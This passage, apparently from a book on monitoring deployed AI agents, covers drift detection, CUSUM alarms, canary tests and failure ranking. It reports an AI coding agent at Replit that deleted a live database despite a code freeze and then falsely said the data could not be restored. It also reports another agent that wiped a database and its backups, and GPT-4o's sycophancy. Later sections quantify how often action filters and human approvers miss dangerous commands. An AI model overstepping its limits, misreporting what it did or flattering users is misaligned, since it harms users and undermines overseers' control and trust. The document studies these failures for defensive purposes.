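### What can change without a new model

| What changes | Example | Do the requests look different? |
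|---|---|---|
| Users | Fraudsters learn which stories work | Perhaps |
| Inputs | Christmas brings more gift returns | Yes |
| Tools | The payment tool times out, and the agent pays some customers twice | No |
| Prompts and documents | An employee shortens the agent's instructions | No |
| Serving software | The model's provider moves it to different chips | No |
| Graders | A stricter employee takes over the reviews | No |

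Outsiders can detect some of these changes. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave its possible first tokens (words or parts of words). Because these probabilities vary between requests, the researchers compared averages. They found 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers, a little over one per service per year. The test costs about 14 cents a year per model and can detect a single step of extra training. But it can't show what changed or whether the answers got worse, and most services don't provide the probabilities it needs.

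A firm's own records may not explain a change either. In Zhang and Esposito's study of an AI interviewer, the largest jump in the agent's scores was an improvement that came seven weeks after the previous release, and nothing in the release log accounted for it. Someone may have changed a setting that the log didn't cover, the vendor may have updated the model without changing its name, or the mix of applicants may have shifted.

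### Changed inputs and changed failures

The shop could monitor its inputs by comparing this week's requests with last month's, for example by length, language or topic. This needs no grader and gives a result immediately, whereas a customer may take 30 days to dispute a refund.

But a change in inputs is a weak sign of a change in failures. If gift returns rise from 5% to 25% of requests and the agent handles them as well as any others, the failure rate stays the same. The failure rate may also jump without any change in what customers write, for example when the payment tool starts to time out. A busy service also has enough data to detect trivial changes. With a million requests a day, a rise in one topic's share from 10% to 10.2% is far too large to be chance, but it is usually harmless.

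Sentinel cases help to separate the two kinds of change. These are fixed requests with known right answers, which the shop reruns regularly. Pan and colleagues list errors on them among the signals of drift. If the agent starts failing on them, a change in what customers ask for can't be the cause. If it fails more often only on live requests, such a change becomes more likely.

The main alarm should still track failures or a close proxy for them. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) suggests monitoring a score linked to the system's purpose, such as how often people correct the system or its error rate for one group of users.

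### Looking at a dashboard every day

Suppose a manager checks every morning whether the failure rate has risen above 1%, using the usual 5% significance threshold. If nothing has changed, one such test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the manager tests each day's requests separately for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

Testing the running total causes fewer false alarms, because each day's total contains most of the same requests as the previous day's. Ten evenly spaced looks still give a 19% chance of a false alarm, and the chance grows with further looks. In *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) simulated 10,000 comparisons between two identical versions of a website. When they looked repeatedly at an ordinary test, the share of comparisons that raised a false alarm climbed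 towards 100%.

Some sequential tests stay valid however often anyone looks. One can be understood as a bet that the failure rate has risen to 2%. The manager starts with a stake of 1, doubles it after every failure, and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 after every success. Each multiplier is the probability of that outcome at a 2% failure rate divided by its probability at 1%. If the true rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is

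0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

The stake then does not grow on average, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The manager can therefore check the stake after every request and raise the alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole test. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) applied this kind of sequential testing to A/B tests that people monitor continuously.

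An always-valid test takes longer than an ordinary one. Maharaj and colleagues found that their method needed two to three times the sample to have the same chance of detecting a difference. They also analysed 2,089 real A/B tests on Adobe's platform. Checking the ordinary test repeatedly gave 901 significant results, and the always-valid method confirmed 593 of them. The other 308 may not all be false alarms, because the stricter method also misses some real differences.

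### The cumulative sum method

The bet has a serious drawback for long-term monitoring, because a long good record delays the detection of a later drop in reliability. Over 10,000 requests at a 1% failure rate, the logarithm of the stake falls by about 31. If the failure rate then doubles, the stake takes roughly another 8,700 requests to recover and reach 20.

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954, solves this by adding up the logarithms and never letting the total fall below zero. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, give the rule as

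new score = max(0, old score + w)

where w depends on the outcome. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, the weights are

failure: w = ln(0.02/0.01) = +0.693

success: w = ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.010

Suppose the score is zero when a refund goes wrong. That failure raises it to 0.69. Thirty successes then lower it to 0.39, and a second failure raises it to 1.08. After that, 107 successes in a row would return it to zero. Only failures that come close together can raise the score to an alarm level of, say, 5.

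At a 1% failure rate, the score loses an average of 0.0031 per request before the floor comes into play. At 2% the average step is

0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.010 = +0.0039

Dividing 5 by 0.0039 gives a delay of roughly 1,300 requests after the change. This overstates the delay because it ignores the floor, which stops early successes from taking the score below zero. An exact calculation, starting from a score of zero, gives an average of about 1,090 requests.

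The table shows exact averages for three alarm levels.

| Alarm level | Requests between false alarms | Requests to detect a rise to 2% | Failures during that delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,800 | 590 | 12 |
| 5 | 58,000 | 1,090 | 22 |
| 7 | 440,000 | 1,600 | 32 |

Half of the failures in the last column would have happened at the old rate. Raising the alarm level from 5 to 7 makes false alarms nearly eight times rarer, but the shop then learns of the change about 500 requests and ten failures later. Unlike the bet, a CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm, so the shop has to choose how often it can tolerate one.

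Making false alarms ten times rarer generally adds about 590 requests to the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) sets out the classical result that, as false alarms become very rare, the delay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the interval between them, divided by the average evidence per observation. CUSUM achieves this limit, so no other alarm rule can do much better with the same data.

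The refund shop receives 4,000 requests in three months, so it would need about 25 days to receive 1,090. If employees review only one request in ten, the delay grows to eight months, during which about 220 failures would occur. Hubig and colleagues found the same problem in hospitals, where the smallest treated only about seven patients a year under each quality measure. Most of their simulated charts had little power to detect a deterioration within the year. They also recommend simulating many records with no change, noting the highest score in each, and setting the alarm level so that only an acceptable share of those scores would exceed it.

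When failures are rarer, detecting a change takes more tasks, but about the same number of failures occur before it is detected. A rise from one failure in 10,000 tasks to two in 10,000 takes about 110,000 tasks to detect, and about 22 of those tasks fail. The operator of a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day could detect this rise in 16 minutes if it could grade every conversation. For failures so severe that 22 would be intolerable, the operator needs alarms on near misses instead.

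The chart detects larger changes faster. A jump to a 5% failure rate takes about 200 requests to detect, ten of them failures. Small changes can go unnoticed for a very long time, because the score tends upwards only when the failure rate exceeds about 1.44%. A second chart with weights set for a smaller rise would detect them sooner, but it would add false alarms.

The chart can also signal that the agent has got worse when the requests have only become harder. Charts of surgeons' results have the same problem when the surgeons begin to see sicker patients. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, built charts for 45 surgeons in Lyon, with weights that depended on each patient's predicted risk.

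The same adjustment would help a chatbot that normally gets 10% of election questions and 1% of other questions wrong. On a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of failure, a wrong answer to an election question adds 0.60 to the score and a right one subtracts 0.095. For other questions, the figures are 0.68 and 0.010. An influx of election questions then does not tend to raise the score unless the chatbot gets more of them wrong than usual.

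### Comparing two versions at the same time

Risk adjustment works only for differences that somebody has measured. When the shop replaces one version with another, it can avoid much of this problem by running both at once. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix does this with canary tests. A small random share of traffic goes to the new version and another share to a copy of the old one. Because the assignment is random, a seasonal rush affects both groups alike, and any difference in results larger than chance would produce must come from the new version.

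Such a comparison takes more data than a CUSUM chart, which treats the old failure rate as known. The shop would need about 2,300 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of telling a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate with a single ordinary test. It would need more if it wanted to be able to stop the test at any time.

Lindon and colleagues built sequential tests because Netflix's developers kept rerunning tests designed to be run only once. The sequential tests also compare the whole range of values, not just averages. For example, Netflix measures the time between pressing play and the start of a film, and a new version can keep the average the same while making a few viewers wait much longer. Similarly, two agents in the refund shop could make the same number of mistakes while one of them occasionally overpaid by a much larger amount.

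A canary test can still miss a drop in reliability in two ways. If both versions share a faulty payment tool, both get worse and the test shows no difference between them. If the shop chooses a measure that doesn't matter, the test will compare the versions accurately on that measure but may miss the drop.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI had the second problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was sycophantic in that it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

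The tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not listed sycophancy as something for them to check, and none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI gave the test figures more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

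The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions late that night, about three days after the rollout began. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the full withdrawal came about five days after the rollout began. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even this quick response came after very heavy use.

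More data from the same A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in its wrong decision to release the update. The test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much people used the model. The model did well on these measures, but it had been trained partly to win approval, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings newly added as a reward. OpenAI thinks this reward may have contributed to the sycophancy, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

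OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B results are good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

Anthropic's case did not involve a new model. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published in September 2025, traced weeks of complaints about Claude to three separate faults in Anthropic's serving software.

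| Fault | Began | Effect | Anthropic's first fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | September 4 |
| A wrong setting on some chips | August 25 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | September 2 |
| A change that exposed a compiler bug | August 25–26 | The model sometimes lost its most probable next token | September 4 |

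Users noticed first and began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't start investigating until late August. The first fault had been active for 30 days when the company deployed a fix.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and small canary groups did not reveal the problem. The tests were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that grades only the final result can miss the fault. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

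The first fault was especially hard to see because it initially affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29 a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic between servers made it much worse, and at the peak two days later it affected 16% of requests. Complaints jumped on August 29, but engineers didn't immediately connect them with the change. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server.

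An overall average would have helped little. Suppose misdirected requests failed 11% of the time and all others 1%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall failure rate would be 1.08%, too small a rise for the CUSUM chart described above to detect. With 16% affected, the rate would be 2.6%, and the chart would raise an alarm after about 600 requests. A separate chart for the misdirected requests would raise an alarm after only about 80 of them. An operator can't know in advance which requests will be misdirected, but it can keep a chart for each group of servers. Since each request appears on only one of those charts, splitting the traffic this way doesn't increase the total number of false alarms.

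Anthropic responded by developing tests that better distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use and build better tools for investigating users' reports.

Users were again the first to notice a problem in spring 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the causes were three changes to the coding product, in which Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, and told the model to write less. At first, neither the company's tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one of them even in tests of the public version. A broader set of tests later found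 that the instruction to write less lowered performance by 3% on one evaluation. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the version customers get, and to test every change to the product's instructions on each model.

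## Ranking failures and intervening

When an alarm goes off, the shop has to decide which failures to deal with first and whether the agent should keep working in the meantime. Both decisions are easier if the shop has already worked out how the agent could fail and how much harm each failure would do.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers in aerospace, car-making and medical devices do this with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team goes through a system part by part and lists the ways each part could fail. For each failure, the team records the likely cause and effects, the signal that would reveal it, and a control that would prevent it or limit the damage. Pan and colleagues adapted the method to AI systems. A few rows for the refund agent might look like this:

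| Failure | Likely cause | Signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a customer twice | The payment tool times out and the agent tries again | More tool errors, longer runs | The tool rejects a second payment for the same item |
| Applies last year's policy | An old document is still in the index | Errors on sentinel cases | The agent must cite a current document |
| Pays the wrong person | Vague instructions, too many permissions | The account doesn't match the order | A separate check before any payment |
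| Misjudges a blurred photograph | Overconfidence | Errors at high stated confidence | The agent passes unclear photographs to an employee |

Engineers traditionally score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores. Suppose an overpayment of €5 scores 2, 7 and 4, while a large payment to a stranger scores 9, 2 and 3. The products are 56 and 54, so the shop would deal with the small overpayments first. A low score for frequency can offset a high one for severity, so this method can rank a rare but disastrous failure below a common, minor one.

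Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, also consider how likely a failure is and how widely its effects spread, but they use severity alone to decide whether a person must look at the failure. They adapted four severity levels from an American military safety standard and assigned a response to each. The last column of the table applies the levels to the refund shop.

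| Level | Meaning | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The whole process is compromised | Stop automated work and escalate at once | The identity check has stopped working |
| Critical | A result is materially wrong, or the system missed something important | A person reviews the case before anyone relies on it | The agent approves a refund for an item the customer never returned |
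| Marginal | The result is worse than it should be but usable | Review a sample from time to time | The refund is right but the explanation is confusing |
| Negligible | The failure has little effect | Handle it automatically or later | A reply takes a few seconds too long |

A failure's severity level depends on more than the amount of money lost. A €40 payment to a stranger is a small loss, but it counts as catastrophic if the identity check failed.

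### A trial on simulated audits

Boston and colleagues tested their ranking on an AI system that checks company accounts for errors. They generated files, including invoices, purchase orders and bank statements, for 120 fictional manufacturers. For 100 of the companies, the system processed one clean set of files and one with a planted error, such as a total that didn't add up. For the other 20 it processed only a clean set, which made 220 runs in all.

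The system found none of the planted errors because of two known faults in how its components were connected. One component read every document as an invoice, and another, which was supposed to compare documents, never received any. The researchers wanted to know what monitoring could still reveal.

The monitors produced 10,453 findings. Fixed rules sent the 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking and the 243 critical ones to people, which cut the number people had to read by a factor of 43. But 220 of the 243 arose because the simulator counted hidden files created by Apple's operating system, which made a monitor report missing documents once in every run. Only the other 23 concerned the system's own behaviour.

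The researchers had expected the findings to vary differently in runs with planted errors than in clean runs, but they couldn't tell the two apart. A component that misreads every document raises the same findings whether or not the figures add up, so the integration faults hid the planted errors completely. A fault that appeared only on some documents, such as very long ones, would probably hide fewer errors.

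The 43-fold reduction measures how much less people would have to read, but not whether they would read the right findings. Misreading documents was one of the two faults that made the system useless, but it produced more than 10,000 findings that were each rated marginal, so the rules sent them all to automatic tracking. An operator could avoid this by grouping findings with the same cause before ranking them. Boston and colleagues' method includes this step, but their experiment routed findings by severity alone.

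They propose monitoring in three stages: first mapping the faults between a system's parts, then detecting errors in individual tasks once engineers have repaired those faults, and finally tracking how reliability changes as the system matures. They tested only the first stage, without production data, and describe the later stages as predictions. Their advice to start monitoring early is still sensible. The refund shop could apply the null result by planting some wrong refunds in a test run. If its monitors look the same as before, a lack of alerts is no evidence that the agent is working.

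### From extra logging to shutdown

Pan and colleagues recommend that the response to a detected risk grow with the risk's severity. The table lists seven responses, roughly from mild to strong.

| Intervention | What it needs in order to work | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra logging | Someone who reads the logs | Storage, reading time and some privacy |
| Abstaining | An agent that can tell when it is likely to be wrong | More cases for employees |
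| Human confirmation | An attentive person with enough information and time | Delay and a limited supply of attention |
| Blocking | A check outside the agent's control that recognises bad actions in time | Some harmless actions blocked |
| Narrowing permissions | Knowledge of what the job requires | Some useful work becomes impossible |
| Rollback | A separate, tested copy and early detection | Storage and the loss of later work |
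| Shutdown | A switch outside the agent's control and another way to do the work | The whole service stops |

Extra logging prevents nothing by itself, so it suits events that look odd but have done no harm. Abstaining can prevent harm if the agent hands over the right cases. The most accurate agent on the Princeton tracker was barely better than chance at telling its successes from its failures, so it would hand over cases almost at random. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a slightly more hopeful result for Claude Code, which stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic can't say whether it asks at the right moments.

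Pan and colleagues want actions to be blocked by a check that sits between the agent and its tools and that the agent cannot disable or alter. Fixed rules can stop clearly forbidden actions, such as a refund above the price of the order. Deciding whether a user wanted an action usually takes a model, and models can block actions the user wanted or allow ones the user didn't. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports results for a check that examines the agent's actions before they take effect. A quick filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. When a slower model reviewed whatever the filter had flagged, wrong blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%.

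With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision to a person, or ends the process if nobody is there.

Narrowing permissions avoids these judgements, because the agent can't take the action at all. A refund agent that can't change a customer's bank details will never enter the wrong account number, but it also can't help a customer who has switched banks. The shop has to decide in advance whether preventing that error matters more than helping those customers.

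Shutdown is the strongest response, but it is useful only if the shop can manage without the agent. If no one on staff remembers how to handle refunds, stopping the agent stops refunds, so managers will hesitate to do it. A sudden stop can also leave work half done, with the money paid but the order still open.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. It still deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

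The freeze was an instruction to the model that the software didn't enforce. The app also used a single database for development and live use, so the agent had permission to do what Lemkin had forbidden. After the deletion, it wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good, so operators need another source of information about what they can recover.

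Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, each published app gets its own production database. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

Being able to undo a failure makes it less severe without making it less frequent. If r is the chance that recovery works, the expected cost of a failure is

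r × cost of recovery + (1 − r) × cost of permanent loss

Suppose a deleted database costs a company €5,000 if it can restore the data and €200,000 if it can't. With a 95% chance of recovery, the expected cost is €14,750, about a fourteenth of the cost without any backup. About two thirds of this comes from the 5% chance that recovery fails, so the company gains more from testing its backups than from making recovery faster.

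A second deletion shows how a backup can fail. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, which provides software for rental businesses. Someone watching the agent would have had nine seconds to react. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the hosting company, Railway, kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data, and that one command could delete both without confirmation.

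Tom's Hardware reported that Railway eventually restored the data, apparently in full, and broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. It would also help the refund shop to hold larger refunds for a day, so that employees could cancel a wrong one, though customers would have to wait. But the delay works only if someone notices the mistake in time. Unlike a missing database, which is obvious within minutes, a wrong refund may look normal until a customer disputes it weeks later.

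### How teams limit unreliable agents

Many teams already rely on limits of this kind. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and carried out 20 case studies between April and November 2025. Their main survey analysis covers 86 agents in live use or pilots. The developers' biggest difficulty was reliability, which they handled mostly by restricting what the agent could do.

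In 68% of the systems for which developers gave a figure, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Such limits keep errors from spreading. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred.

In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had fixed the order of the main tasks in advance. One team's agent could diagnose faults and write reports for engineers but couldn't change the live system. Other teams tested changes in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm, or gave the agent only the permissions of the employee using it. Several released an agent to their own staff first, because colleagues are easier to reach and mistakes do less harm. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran inside a sandbox.

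Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues did not compare failure rates with and without the limits, so their evidence describes what teams do but not how well it works. The sample also over-represents projects that had reached live use and the researchers' own contacts. Some questions had few respondents. For example, 74% said that people check the agent's output, but only 31 answered, so the share among similar teams could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

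Frequent stops have also become less practical as agents have become able to work for longer on their own. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Half of these stretches lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An agent can take many steps in 45 minutes, and few people will approve each one.

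### Human approval as a safeguard

In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the figures also fit other explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some people may have just changed a setting they found annoying. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The people who interrupt most may not be the ones who approve everything automatically. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical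 context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study counts interventions but doesn't show how many failures they prevented.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue, the habit of accepting prompts without examining them, as a core vulnerability. Users of Claude Code accept 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the agent's actions are harmless, so users could be right to accept that many prompts, and an experiment is needed to show whether they are paying attention.

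Anthropic commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have refused about 16.

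A safeguard reduces the failures that take effect by the share it catches:

failures that take effect = attempted failures × (1 − catch rate)

If a person approved every action and caught 13.6% of failures, the refund agent's failure rate would fall only from 1% to 0.86%. A catch rate of 89% would reduce it to 0.11%. The shop shouldn't expect either figure, though, because the testers were working on a practice project with nothing of their own at stake, the dangerous commands involved software rather than refunds, and the company that ran the comparison sells the automatic check.

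Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, so the difference doesn't show that the check prevented harm.

Human approval did better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent doing everyday tasks. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and another relied on a model's review. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things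 and reading private information.

The rules gave the weakest protection. People who set them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than people who were asked to approve each action, and 14.5 points fewer than the automatic review did. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent most of the decisions back to them. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in their group.

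Approving each action therefore did at least as well as automatic review in Yan's experiment and far worse in Anthropic's. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, so they had less time to tire. But Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't fully explain the difference. Yan's prompts also described each action in ordinary language, which may have made the unwanted ones easier to recognise.

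Other evidence suggests that uninformative prompts are a real problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made the consequences clear, usually because it showed a command without its effect on the files. These reports show how approval fails but not how often. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that users may need more information than the action itself contains to judge it. An employee who sees only "refund €45 to this customer" can't know that the agent already refunded the customer for the same kettle yesterday.

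A shop could therefore show the order's history next to each proposed refund. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone. It warns against treating a long run of approvals as a sign of trust, since people may approve out of habit or because they have a deadline.

Operators can also have agents ask people for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. It blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls were irreversible. If an agent asked only about those, a person would see one prompt for every 125 actions. However, the estimate comes from a model that classified each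 call without seeing the whole task. Also, any irreversible action that the gate wrongly sorted as low-risk would go ahead without a prompt.

People seem to look harder at some decisions than at others. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but a plan gives a person more to judge than a single command does. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its experiment didn't test that kind of careful review. The refund shop could test its employees by occasionally showing them refunds they should refuse, with payment disabled, and counting how many they catch.

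## Repairing faults and checking that reliability improves

Blocking a bad refund limits the damage but leaves the fault in place. Engineers remove faults through a cycle called failure reporting, analysis and corrective action. They report the failure, find its cause, correct it and verify that the correction worked. *MIL-HDBK-2155, MILITARY HANDBOOK* (1995) describes such a system for American military equipment and stresses timely and disciplined use of failure data.

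For example, when the refund agent pays a customer twice after a timeout, the underlying cause is that the payment tool accepts a second payment for the same item, so an engineer changes the tool to reject the second payment. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of American defence systems, the purpose of verification is to confirm that the old failure has gone or become rarer and to check that no new one has appeared.

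### What counts as a repair

Pan and colleagues count retraining, revised policies and tighter controls as repairs to an AI system. The shop could try to stop double payments in several ways.

| Repair | How it would work | What else it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| New tool check | The tool rejects a second payment for the same item | Customers owed a second, partial refund |
| Tighter permission | Only an employee can retry a payment | Waiting times after a timeout |
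| Changed prompt | The agent must look up the order before retrying | Possibly any reply |
| Retraining | The model learns from timeouts handled correctly | Possibly anything the model does |

Suppose double payments happened once in 1,000 requests. By the rule of three, the shop would need 3,000 requests without a double payment to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen, and collecting them would take more than two months. Knowing the cause allows a faster test. Suppose the old agent paid twice after one timeout in five. Engineers can force timeouts in a test copy, and 14 in a row without a double payment would give the same confidence.

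The overall failure rate is a poor guide to whether one repair worked. Defence engineers use a fix effectiveness factor, the fraction by which a repair reduces the rate of the failure it targets. If the agent fails on 1% of requests and a tenth of the failures are double payments, a repair that prevents 80% of the double payments lowers the overall rate only to 0.92%. The shop would need about 230,000 requests from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, so it should count double payments separately.

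### The power-law model

Over many repairs, the failure rate should fall. Engineers call this reliability growth, and they often describe it with a power law:

N(t) = λt^β

Here N(t) is the expected number of failures in the first t tasks, λ sets the scale, and β describes the trend. Reliability is improving if β is below 1, constant if β equals 1, and getting worse if β is above 1. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve:

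current rate = λβt^(β−1) = β × N(t)/t

The current rate is therefore β times the average rate so far. If 100 failures occur in the first 10,000 tasks and β is 0.6, the model gives these figures:

| Tasks so far | Failures so far | Average rate | Current rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 398 | 0.40% | 0.24% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,585 | 0.16% | 0.095% |

Ten times as much use cuts the failure rate by a factor of only 2.5. Cutting it by a factor of ten, from 0.6% to 0.06%, would take about 3.2 million tasks, and users would experience about 3,200 failures during those tasks.

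The value of β has to come from data. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* reports that industrial improvement programmes typically have values equivalent to a β between 0.4 and 0.7. For r failures at times t₁ to tᵣ in a test of length T, it gives the estimate

β = (r − 1) / [ln(T/t₁) + … + ln(T/tᵣ)]

Early failures make the logarithms large and β small. In NIST's example, a system fails ten times in 1,500 hours, mostly in the first half, and β is 0.48. The average time between failures over the whole test is 150 hours, but the estimate for the end of the test is 310 hours. The 80% confidence interval is wide, from 158 to 549 hours, because there are only ten failures.

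The power law began as an observation about aircraft accessories in 1964, and an AI system may not follow it. The law describes a smooth curve, but real reliability improves in steps, when somebody makes a repair. Use alone won't improve an agent. The National Research Council adds that reliability growth is specific to the conditions of use. If engineers test a system in the cold, fix what fails and then test it in the heat, its reliability may drop even though it has fewer faults. Similarly, a refund agent that improved all spring could do worse at Christmas.

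### Why later repairs achieve less

Littlewood and Strigini illustrate diminishing returns with the testing of a command and control system. After selected failures, they used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

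Between the first row and the last, test time grew 11.7-fold and mean time to failure grew 3.6-fold. A power law with a β of about 0.47 would give the same increase in mean time to failure.

The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Suppose an agent has one fault that makes one request in 100 fail and another that makes one in 10,000 fail. The first will probably appear within a few hundred requests, and repairing it removes 99% of the failures. The second takes about 10,000 requests to appear, and repairing it removes the remaining 1%. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error once in about 5,000 years of running. A better statistical model wouldn't help with such faults, because they produce too few failures to learn from.

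This explanation assumes that faults are separate and that engineers can remove them one at a time, as they can in a payment tool. That may not be true of a language model, because retraining the model to correct one mistake can change its behaviour elsewhere. Its failure rate could therefore fall more slowly than the power law predicts, or rise.

### Apparent improvement in self-driving cars

To see whether repairs are working, the shop has to divide its number of failures by the amount of use. Random variation can still mislead it. If it makes a repair after its worst month, it will usually see fewer failures the next month, even if the repair did nothing.

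Pan and colleagues looked for improvement in their two years of California disengagement records. For each company they fitted

expected disengagements in a month = miles driven × e^(a + b × month)

The miles adjust for exposure, and b gives the monthly trend. The ranges below follow from their standard errors.

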